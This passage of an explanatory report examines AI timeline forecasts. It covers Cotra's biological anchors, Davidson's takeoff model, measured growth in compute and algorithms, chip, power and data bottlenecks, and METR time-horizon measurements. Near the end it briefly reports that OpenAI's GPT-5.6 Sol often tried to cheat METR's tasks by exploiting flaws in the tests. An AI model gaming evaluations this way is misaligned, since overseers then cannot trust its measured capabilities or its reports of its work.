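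The genome anchor also assumes a network that computes as much as a brain, but with only as many weights as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, which is easier than searching among the brains themselves, and engineers might be able to do the same. Cotra doubted that they could do so soon, because it would mean cutting the number of weights by a factor of hundreds of thousands. If it were easy, a few million dollars should have been enough in 2020 to train a small network to learn new video games as quickly as people do, and no such network existed. *Biological Anchors* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raised the further difficulty that a Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours.

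The simplest anchor, the lifetime anchor, is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is what a brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second does in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra thought this far too low, because neural networks learn much more slowly than children. GPT-3 trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with knowledge from evolution. She therefore raised the figure a thousandfold, to 10<sup>27</sup>.

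If 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, had been enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. Cotra therefore ruled out everything below that level and assigned less probability to values up to 10<sup>27</sup>, which raised the lifetime median to 10<sup>28</sup> and barely changed most of the others.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
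|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about a thousand times the computation of a brain growing up | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, as many weights as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
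| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. The weights are judgements, as Cotra said, and so is much else in the table.

### From FLOP to a date

Three trends determine when a developer can afford the requirement:

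- Price. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. Cotra expected the price to halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold.
- Spending. She expected the largest run to cost $1 billion in 2025. The cost would then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP.
- Algorithmic progress. She expected better methods to halve the compute needed every two to three years.

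On these assumptions, $1 billion in 2025 buys 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Five years of better methods make that worth about four times as much, or 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by 2020 standards. The medium-horizon anchor requires about twenty million times that. The three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year after 2025, so the run becomes affordable in the mid-2040s.

Cotra did this for the full range of each anchor and took a weighted average of the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the probabilities of transformative AI as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. She also thought the model overstated the chance of very early dates because it left out obstacles such as regulation. In her view, it also understated the chance of arrival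 later in the century, because by then researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI.

Four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though their requirements were orders of magnitude apart. The dates are this close mostly because of exponential growth, so they do little to confirm one another independently. When effective compute grows 2.5 times a year, a requirement a thousand times larger delays the date by less than eight years. The growth rate therefore matters at least as much as the choice of anchor, though Cotra spent most of her time on the anchors.

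### Letting AI speed up the research

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson makes the pace of progress depend on how much effort goes into research on chips and algorithms, whereas Cotra set that pace in advance. In his model, effort grows as AI becomes more valuable, first because investors spend more and then because AI does some of the research itself. The model keeps Cotra's assumption about how AGI will be reached. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where both worked, describes AGI in this framework as the result of improving and scaling up current approaches, without a new algorithmic paradigm.

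Davidson guessed that when AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would already have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The speed-up then grows as AI takes over more of the work. In simulations, this speed-up cut the time AI took to go from 20% to 100% of the economy's cognitive tasks by a factor of about 2.5. Davidson also allowed for factors the model left out, and estimated a 25% chance that this transition would take less than one year and a 50% chance that it would take less than three.

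These odds depend heavily on how hard AGI is to build. Davidson's median requirement was 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods. When the requirement was 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, the chance of a step shorter than a year rose to 40%, because an AGI that is easy to build can't be much harder to build than its predecessors. But for a given difficulty, AGI arrives later if the transition is faster. If AI becomes useful for research only shortly before AGI, people have to do nearly all the earlier work without its help. In the model, making the transition two years shorter delayed AGI by three years.

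Davidson's best guess is that automating all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them. This is a compromise between two comparisons. The first is with chimpanzees, which probably couldn't do 20% of our cognitive tasks even with a brain adapted to them. Human brains have only about three times as many connections as theirs, and making a network three times as large and training it on three times as much data takes about ten times the compute, so the gap might be small. The second comparison, with past automation, suggests a larger gap. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, mostly in farming, using methods that didn't help automate the rest. AI could likewise do a fifth of today's tasks long before it can do them all.

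Davidson's changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Astral Codex Ten's review of how the forecast fared. Those changes do not explain most of what Cotra's forecast missed between 2020 and 2025, because AI did little to speed up its own development in those years.

### How fast effective compute really grew

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* extends the comparison to Cotra's. Both forecasters had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Hardware and spending increased physical compute by a factor of 3.6 a year, which coincidentally matches the growth both had expected from all sources combined, and better methods tripled what each FLOP could achieve each year.

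Cotra's assumptions were nearly right about the hardware. When the forecast was made, the record for a training run was around 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and her assumptions implied a largest run of about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, released that year, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

Their mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress. They expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, but the measured figure was 200%. Over five years, methods would become nearly four times as efficient at the expected rate and about 240 times as efficient at the measured rate.

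Cotra's figure came mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of image-recognition programs. They retrained six published models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built, and because it might require advances in several areas at once. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

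The adjustment was in the wrong direction, but removing it would not have been enough, because halving every 16 months is an improvement of only about 70% a year. The larger problem was the choice of task, matching a 2012 image recogniser, which was easy by 2019. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and a hard one. The 200% figure also depends on the choice of task, so it is less solid than the figure for hardware.

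The latest figures for physical compute are higher still. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models is growing fivefold a year. If methods still improve threefold a year, effective compute is growing about fifteenfold. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year. The largest training runs have outpaced chip sales partly by lasting longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in their scale since 2018 to this. Cotra and Davidson didn't account for longer runs, and runs can't keep getting longer forever.

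Crox used Epoch AI's numbers in Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030. The faster growth rates alone moved the date for full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from assuming that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the requirement from 10<sup>36</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. That assumption is much harder to check than a growth rate.

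Cotra's medium-horizon anchor gives a similar date without it. Grok 4's training used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, equivalent to about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods if methods have become 240 times more efficient since then. The anchor requires 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, some 250,000 times more. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it would reach that level in a little over five years, in late 2030, some fourteen years earlier than with Cotra's growth rates.

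### The early objections in hindsight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, called Cotra's approach "the trick that never works". He argued that engineers and evolution search for intelligence in completely different ways, so the computation evolution needed is a poor guide to how much engineers will need. *Biological Anchors* illustrates this worry with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. Yudkowsky also expected new methods that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

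Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the weaknesses critics had found but still thought the method useful for setting limits on the date.

Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. The reason he stressed, that new methods would replace current ones, has held up less well, since AI has improved mainly through more compute and better versions of existing methods. The nearest thing to a new paradigm came in 2024, with models that reason at length before answering. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges this change too small to count as the break he predicted, which seems fair. But he argued that AI would come early either because current methods succeeded quickly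 or because new ones replaced them, and so far the first has happened.

His doubt about the anchors themselves is still unresolved, because nobody will know how much compute transformative AI needs until somebody builds it. The lifetime anchor already looks too low. Grok 4's training run used about ten times the anchor's median of 10<sup>28</sup> in effective compute, and AI has not yet had an effect like the industrial revolution's. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also rules out the short-horizon anchor, on the grounds that AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, and a system can learn from short examples and then do long tasks. Today's models learned mostly by predicting the next word, with some later training on longer chains of steps, so their success at tasks lasting hours is some evidence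 that short-horizon training carries over to longer tasks.

The blogger Nostalgebraist made the more technical criticism that a long, complicated model can depend almost entirely on one or two inputs. In Cotra's model, he argued, the important input was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because enough decades of falling prices make even an absurd requirement affordable. He also mentioned briefly that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* made the similar criticism that the compute requirement spanned more than twenty orders of magnitude, while the growth rates had received relatively little attention. Nostalgebraist's general point was correct, but the input that turned out to matter was algorithmic progress rather than the price of computing.

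A better test of the model's sensitivity might have shown this in advance. The 2022 test in *Biological Anchors* changed the weights, the spending limit, economic growth, the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress all at once. Faster algorithmic progress pulled the median earlier while several other changes pushed it later, so the small net shift, from 2052 to about 2065, showed little about the effect of any one of them. Marius Hobbhahn found that the underlying fault was Cotra's use of single values, rather than ranges, for the price trend and algorithmic progress. This made the forecast too confident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as 2030.

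### Scaling networks compared with re-running evolution

By the same arithmetic, Grok 4's training run is 14.3 factors of ten short of the evolution anchor's 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Closing that gap would take about 26 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, or about 14 years at 10.7 times a year.

The rate that applies depends on whether better methods would reduce the computing power the simulation needs. For neural networks, algorithmic progress means better designs, better data and better ways of adjusting the weights. The computing power needed to re-run evolution depends on the number of animals, how long they live and how much computing each brain does, and a better way of training language models changes none of these.

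A designed search could still waste less computation than evolution did. Cotra noted, for example, that natural populations grow as large as their habitat can support, which is probably much larger than a search needs. But hardly anyone is working on such savings, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Cotra also left them out of the anchor deliberately, to offset computation she might have missed, such as simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons. Physical compute is therefore the safer measure for this route.

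The table starts from Grok 4 in mid-2025 and assumes each growth rate stays constant. For the neural networks, the starting point includes the estimated gain from better methods since 2020.

| Target | FLOP required | Yearly growth | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon network | 10<sup>31</sup> | 10.7 times | 2027 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 10.7 times | 2030 |
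| Davidson's median for AGI | 10<sup>36</sup> | 10.7 times | 2032 |
| Long-horizon network | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10.7 times | 2034 |
| Evolution, if future gains in method helped it equally | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10.7 times | 2039 |
| Evolution, physical compute at Epoch AI's latest rate | 10<sup>41</sup> | 5 times | 2046 |
| Evolution, physical compute at the rate in Crox's comparison | 10<sup>41</sup> | 3.6 times | 2051 |

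These are the years in which enough compute would become available, which may differ from the years in which the systems would work. On physical compute alone, re-running evolution would become possible more than a decade after training even the long-horizon network. Developers with enough compute to re-run evolution would long since have been able to train a larger network than any of the neural-network anchors requires. The evolution date is useful only as a late bound for someone who doubts that neural networks will ever be enough but accepts that repeating evolution's search would succeed.

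Even as a bound, it is unreliable because it depends on two more decades of growth at about the present rate, which Cotra's own limits would not allow. If the price of computing falls a millionfold from its 2020 level and then stops falling, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP will cost 10<sup>18</sup> dollars, about ten thousand times the world's current annual output. Training the medium-horizon network would take only about five more years of such growth.

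## Whether chips, power and data can keep growing

A date such as 2030 for the medium-horizon network depends on computing power continuing to grow at close to its recent pace. The supply-side argument for slower timelines is that part of this growth came from diverting existing resources to AI. Factories that made phone processors now make AI chips, memory makers have switched production lines, and technology companies have redirected their investment. Once nearly all of a resource goes to AI, the amount available to AI can grow only as fast as the total supply.

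### Growth that can happen only once

Around the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is the usual unit of comparison. By Epoch AI's count, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But the capacity added each year is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. As new chips come to make up most of the total, its growth has to fall towards 2.5-fold too. Epoch AI also sees hints that growth in additions is slowing further, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

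The diversion of chip production from other uses to AI probably explains a good part of the 2.5-fold annual growth. The performance of a single chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so the number of chips must be rising by more than half each year. Yet Wiblin points out in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the stock of machines that print chips is growing by only 20% a year. If AI's share of their output stopped rising, these figures imply that new capacity would grow about 1.9-fold a year, doubling every thirteen months. This is a rough estimate, because newer chips also use more silicon and factories can get more out of each machine.

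The clearest case is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That shift would give AI over 40% more silicon even if total output did not grow. Taking the remaining 14% would increase its supply by only about another sixth. AI could then displace phone chips from TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process, but that too could happen only once.

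Memory makers have more capacity left to divert to AI, but the converted production lines would make fewer bits. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device sales would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need in 2026. Converting those lines would therefore yield only about a quarter more high-bandwidth memory.

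The leading AI companies can also take a larger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the total in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing around fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. But even using all the world's chips would raise the three companies' compute at most fivefold, a little over a year's growth at OpenAI's pace. Longer training runs are another source of growth that will soon run out. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027.

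Growth also depends on money. Wiblin puts capital spending on AI in 2026 at about $600 billion. Investment in computing hardware has grown roughly 2.5-fold a year for a decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. At that rate, annual spending on AI would exceed the world's present economic output in about six years. Spending growth has to slow before then, unless AI makes the economy much larger.

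### Which limit comes first

In 2026 the tightest limit is factory capacity for chips and memory. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to fall short of demand until about early 2028, because it must build more cleanrooms before it can install more equipment. TSMC is spending up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that new 3-nanometre factories should begin volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028.

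Later in the decade, the limit may become the supply of chipmaking machines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features of a chip. Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects ASML to be the main constraint on AI compute by 2030. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with Patel, reports that ASML makes about 70 machines a year, rising to 100 by 2030, and that each gigawatt of AI chips needs 3.5 machines. The 700 or so machines in existence by 2030 could therefore support at most 200 gigawatts of AI chips. These figures are second-hand, and the ceiling would rise if factories needed less machine time per chip.

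Electricity was the bigger worry in 2024 and 2025. By late 2025 AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the peak demand of New York State. Chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year, so if the computing capacity added each year grows 2.5-fold annually, the power for new chips has to grow about 1.8-fold. Builders have kept up so far. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Patel does not expect power to hold back growth in the United States. A limit on the power at a single site is easier to foresee. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that a campus of one to five gigawatts could support training runs of 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. If runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>,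 they will pass the top of that range in mid-2029, and developers will have to spread each run over several sites.

Money and construction time reinforce each other, because investors want to see a return on one project before they pay for one ten times as large, and larger projects take longer to finish. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, estimates the wait between planning a project and having its product:

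| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

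On average, a tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times move that to about 2035. The estimate is sensitive to how fast builders can work. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. There is no sign yet of the slowdown in spending. By November 2026 OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. But the longest lead times in the table apply to investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, a scale that individual companies are only now approaching.

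A slowdown between about 2028 and 2030 seems likely if AI has not transformed the economy by then. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth can last until the end of the decade, when the largest models would use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. It names chip and energy shortages, a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation as the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown.

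### From slower compute to later dates

*Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post, gives the simplest calculation. If the trend at the time of writing continued, a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the post considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it considers implausible. Once spending stops rising, the compute a company can buy increases only as prices fall, so growth slows from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year. The compute in training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, then take 22 years to grow by that factor again. The post probably overstates the slowdown, because chipmakers with high profit margins would have to cut prices when demand stopped growing.

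Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to ability. Their measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. The research organisation METR had found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Their model has three assumptions:

- The time horizon depends only on effective compute (training compute times *A*, the efficiency of the methods).
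- *A* improves at a rate proportional to *A*<sup>1−β</sup>*E*<sup>λ</sup>. *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
- Training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute.

If *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that rate. Both parts of effective compute then grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of research compute. Since compute and time horizons had each grown at a roughly constant rate, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two rates are proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen a seven-month doubling time for time horizons to fourteen months.

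They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, training compute varies while the methods stay nearly the same, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for models that had too little training data for their size, though the largest models fell slightly below the line. The test supports the assumption about training compute, but it cannot show whether experiments drive better methods.

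Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. They assumed that growth would then stay at its 2029–2030 rate. With this slowdown, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown begins.

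Recent progress does not fit the model well. According to Wiblin, the time horizon has doubled about every four months since mid-2024, or grown about eightfold a year. If the horizon were strictly proportional to compute, growth in OpenAI's compute should have risen from roughly 3.3-fold to eightfold a year, but it rose only to about fourfold. The most likely explanation is that companies used reinforcement learning heavily on coding tasks. By July 2026 the best models could complete many tasks of 12 to 24 hours, and three or four more doublings would take them to a working month. If the faster pace lasts, that will happen during 2027, too early for a slowdown in 2028 to delay it. The method is still useful for more distant milestones, but the 2033 date looks too late.

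### Whether revenue and better methods could fill the gap

AI companies' fast-growing revenue could pay for more building, which would weaken the argument that investors will become too nervous to keep funding it. Wiblin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for revenue of more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, compared with the roughly $600 billion a year that the data centres built in 2026 would have to earn. But more revenue doesn't help if there are too few factories to make the chips. Chiam and colleagues note that the large cloud companies would already be spending more if they could get the chips. For now, much of the extra money goes into higher prices. The cost of renting an H100 chip rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, even though much better chips were on sale.

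Growing sales also compete with research for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a given model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the amount of text that AI systems process was growing about tenfold. The demand estimate is very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, companies will have to choose between serving customers and running experiments. Revenue would therefore do more to ease the financial limit expected around 2030 than the chip shortage of 2026 to 2028.

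The other reply is that better methods will keep raising effective compute even if the supply of chips grows more slowly. That depends on how much researchers need new chips to find those methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods improved about 3.5-fold a year while OpenAI's compute grew about 3.3-fold, so effective compute grew more than elevenfold a year. If growth in compute fell to 1.4-fold a year and methods kept improving at the old rate, effective compute would still grow almost fivefold a year. If methods depend on experimental compute as the model assumes, their improvement would also slow to about 1.4-fold a year, and effective compute would roughly double each year.

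The historical record doesn't show which is right, because compute, the number of researchers and the quality of methods all rose together. Epoch AI agrees that less compute would mean fewer or smaller experiments and make new methods harder to find. But the assumption that only compute matters is extreme, and Whitfill and colleagues say they chose it partly for simplicity. When they include researchers in the model, a compute slowdown holds back progress less, as long as research labour keeps growing. AI could supply that labour, which might lead to a software intelligence explosion, but in their main model they assume this can't happen.

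### When human text runs short

Developers may run out of high-quality human text to train on later this decade, according to an estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite. This "data wall" looks easier to get past than the limit on chips, because developers can now use computing power to generate training data through reinforcement learning. Over the past year, reinforcement learning and other later stages of training have begun to use as much compute as pre-training, or more.

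A model that simply trains on its own output tends to stop improving or get worse. To avoid this, developers can use extra computation to find answers better than the model's usual ones, either by searching or by checking many attempts, and then train the model on those answers. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by repeating this cycle without any human games. But the rules of chess determine who won, and many subjects have no such easy test. Where the approach does work, it reduces the need for text but increases the need for chips, so it cannot help much if chips are scarce.

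### Four ways past a ceiling

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which they define as a system more capable than large organisations of people. This definition is more demanding than most. All four pathways could happen at once, and each has its own bottleneck.

The main question for scaling is whether money, chips, energy and data can grow for long enough. Some think millions or billions of fast human-level systems would probably amount to superintelligence, even if no single system were smarter than a person.

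The difficulty with new paradigms, such as a completely different kind of network or training procedure, is finding them. Research tends to get harder as a field matures. For example, keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. It is also nearly impossible to forecast when a breakthrough will happen.

Recursive self-improvement could stall because of what the report calls the evaluation problem. A system that improves itself needs reliable feedback on whether each change made it more generally intelligent, and nobody knows how to provide that quickly and with few resources for abilities beyond human level. Self-improvement might also need rapidly increasing resources, including compute for larger experiments.

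Groups of AI agents might achieve what no single agent could, as companies and research institutes do with people. Human groups benefit from specialists who know different things, but the agents in an AI group are often copies of one model with different instructions. It is unclear whether copies gain anything beyond working in parallel. A freeze in investment would affect this pathway least. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and methods alone would cut the cost of running a given AI workload to a quarter or less each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

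A ceiling on scaling would probably push effort towards new paradigms, as the report also expects. As long as larger training runs reliably produce better models, a company that moves chips and researchers to an untried design gives up a nearly certain gain. The new design also has to compete with one that thousands of people have spent years refining. As the gains from scaling shrink, a company gives up less by trying something new. Companies would also still have the chips they had bought, far more than earlier researchers ever had for experiments.

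This makes it hard to predict how a ceiling would affect the speed of the transition. In the equation Whitfill and colleagues use, a fixed amount of experimental compute keeps producing better methods, but the percentage rate of improvement falls. That describes a steady stream of improvements and leaves out the chance of a new paradigm. If a new paradigm arrived after several years of slow progress, human-level AI would come later than current trends suggest, but the compute overhang Altman worried about could make the transition from there to superhuman AI faster.

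## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters who rely on computing power have to guess how much ability a given amount of it will produce. A more direct method is to measure what AI can do, plot the results over time and extend the line. Forecasters most often do this with METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Engineers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's chart, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

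### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It asks contractors to complete tasks in programming, machine learning or cybersecurity as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of a very slow attempt. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions as the AI. For some tasks, especially long ones, METR has no reliable timing and uses an estimate.

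AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a command line, then attempt the same tasks. Each model made about eight attempts at every task in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and now makes six. Software scores the answers, and reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time a person needs. One way to write it is:

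P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>k</sup>)

P is the probability that the AI succeeds, t is the human time, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which (t / h)<sup>k</sup> equals a quarter. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If k is smaller, the curve is flatter and the two horizons are further apart.

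A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. An AI with a 50% horizon of a given length may always succeed at some tasks of that length and always fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR first estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task counts as long only if it is hard to divide, so solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

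### The trend since 2019

The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

These are METR's later estimates for some of the leading models:

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
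|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

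The time horizon grew twelvefold in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, doubling about every three and a half months. The four-month doubling time usually quoted for the period since 2024 is less certain than the seven-month estimate, because it depends on which tasks METR uses.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The early GPT-4 models did worse on the new tasks and GPT-5 did 55% better, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new set is an improvement, but acknowledges that it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. The recent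 doubling time of about three months is therefore partly a result of the change in tasks.

Even people who follow these figures closely have extrapolated too cautiously. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 had already reached around 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra had given too much weight to the slower long-run trend.

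### Why the test reached its ceiling

To locate the 50% point, METR needs many tasks that the AI fails as well as tasks it completes. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less. Even the enlarged set was nearly saturated by early 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Once a model solves almost every task, its estimated horizon depends on a few very long ones, and METR had human timings for only five of the 31 longest. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide.

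When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Before that result came out, Todd had guessed about 40 hours in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, based on the model's score on Anthropic's internal index. METR's interval includes both 16 and 40 hours, so the test could not show which was closer to the true value.

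When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol made such attempts more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November 2026, reports results from a new set of tasks, some far longer and some more open-ended than those in the earlier set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon was 16 hours in March, and doubling every four months would have brought it to 40 hours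 by about September, so the new result is close to the old trend. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the one-week horizon is much less certain than the one-hour horizon METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### From a doubling time to a date

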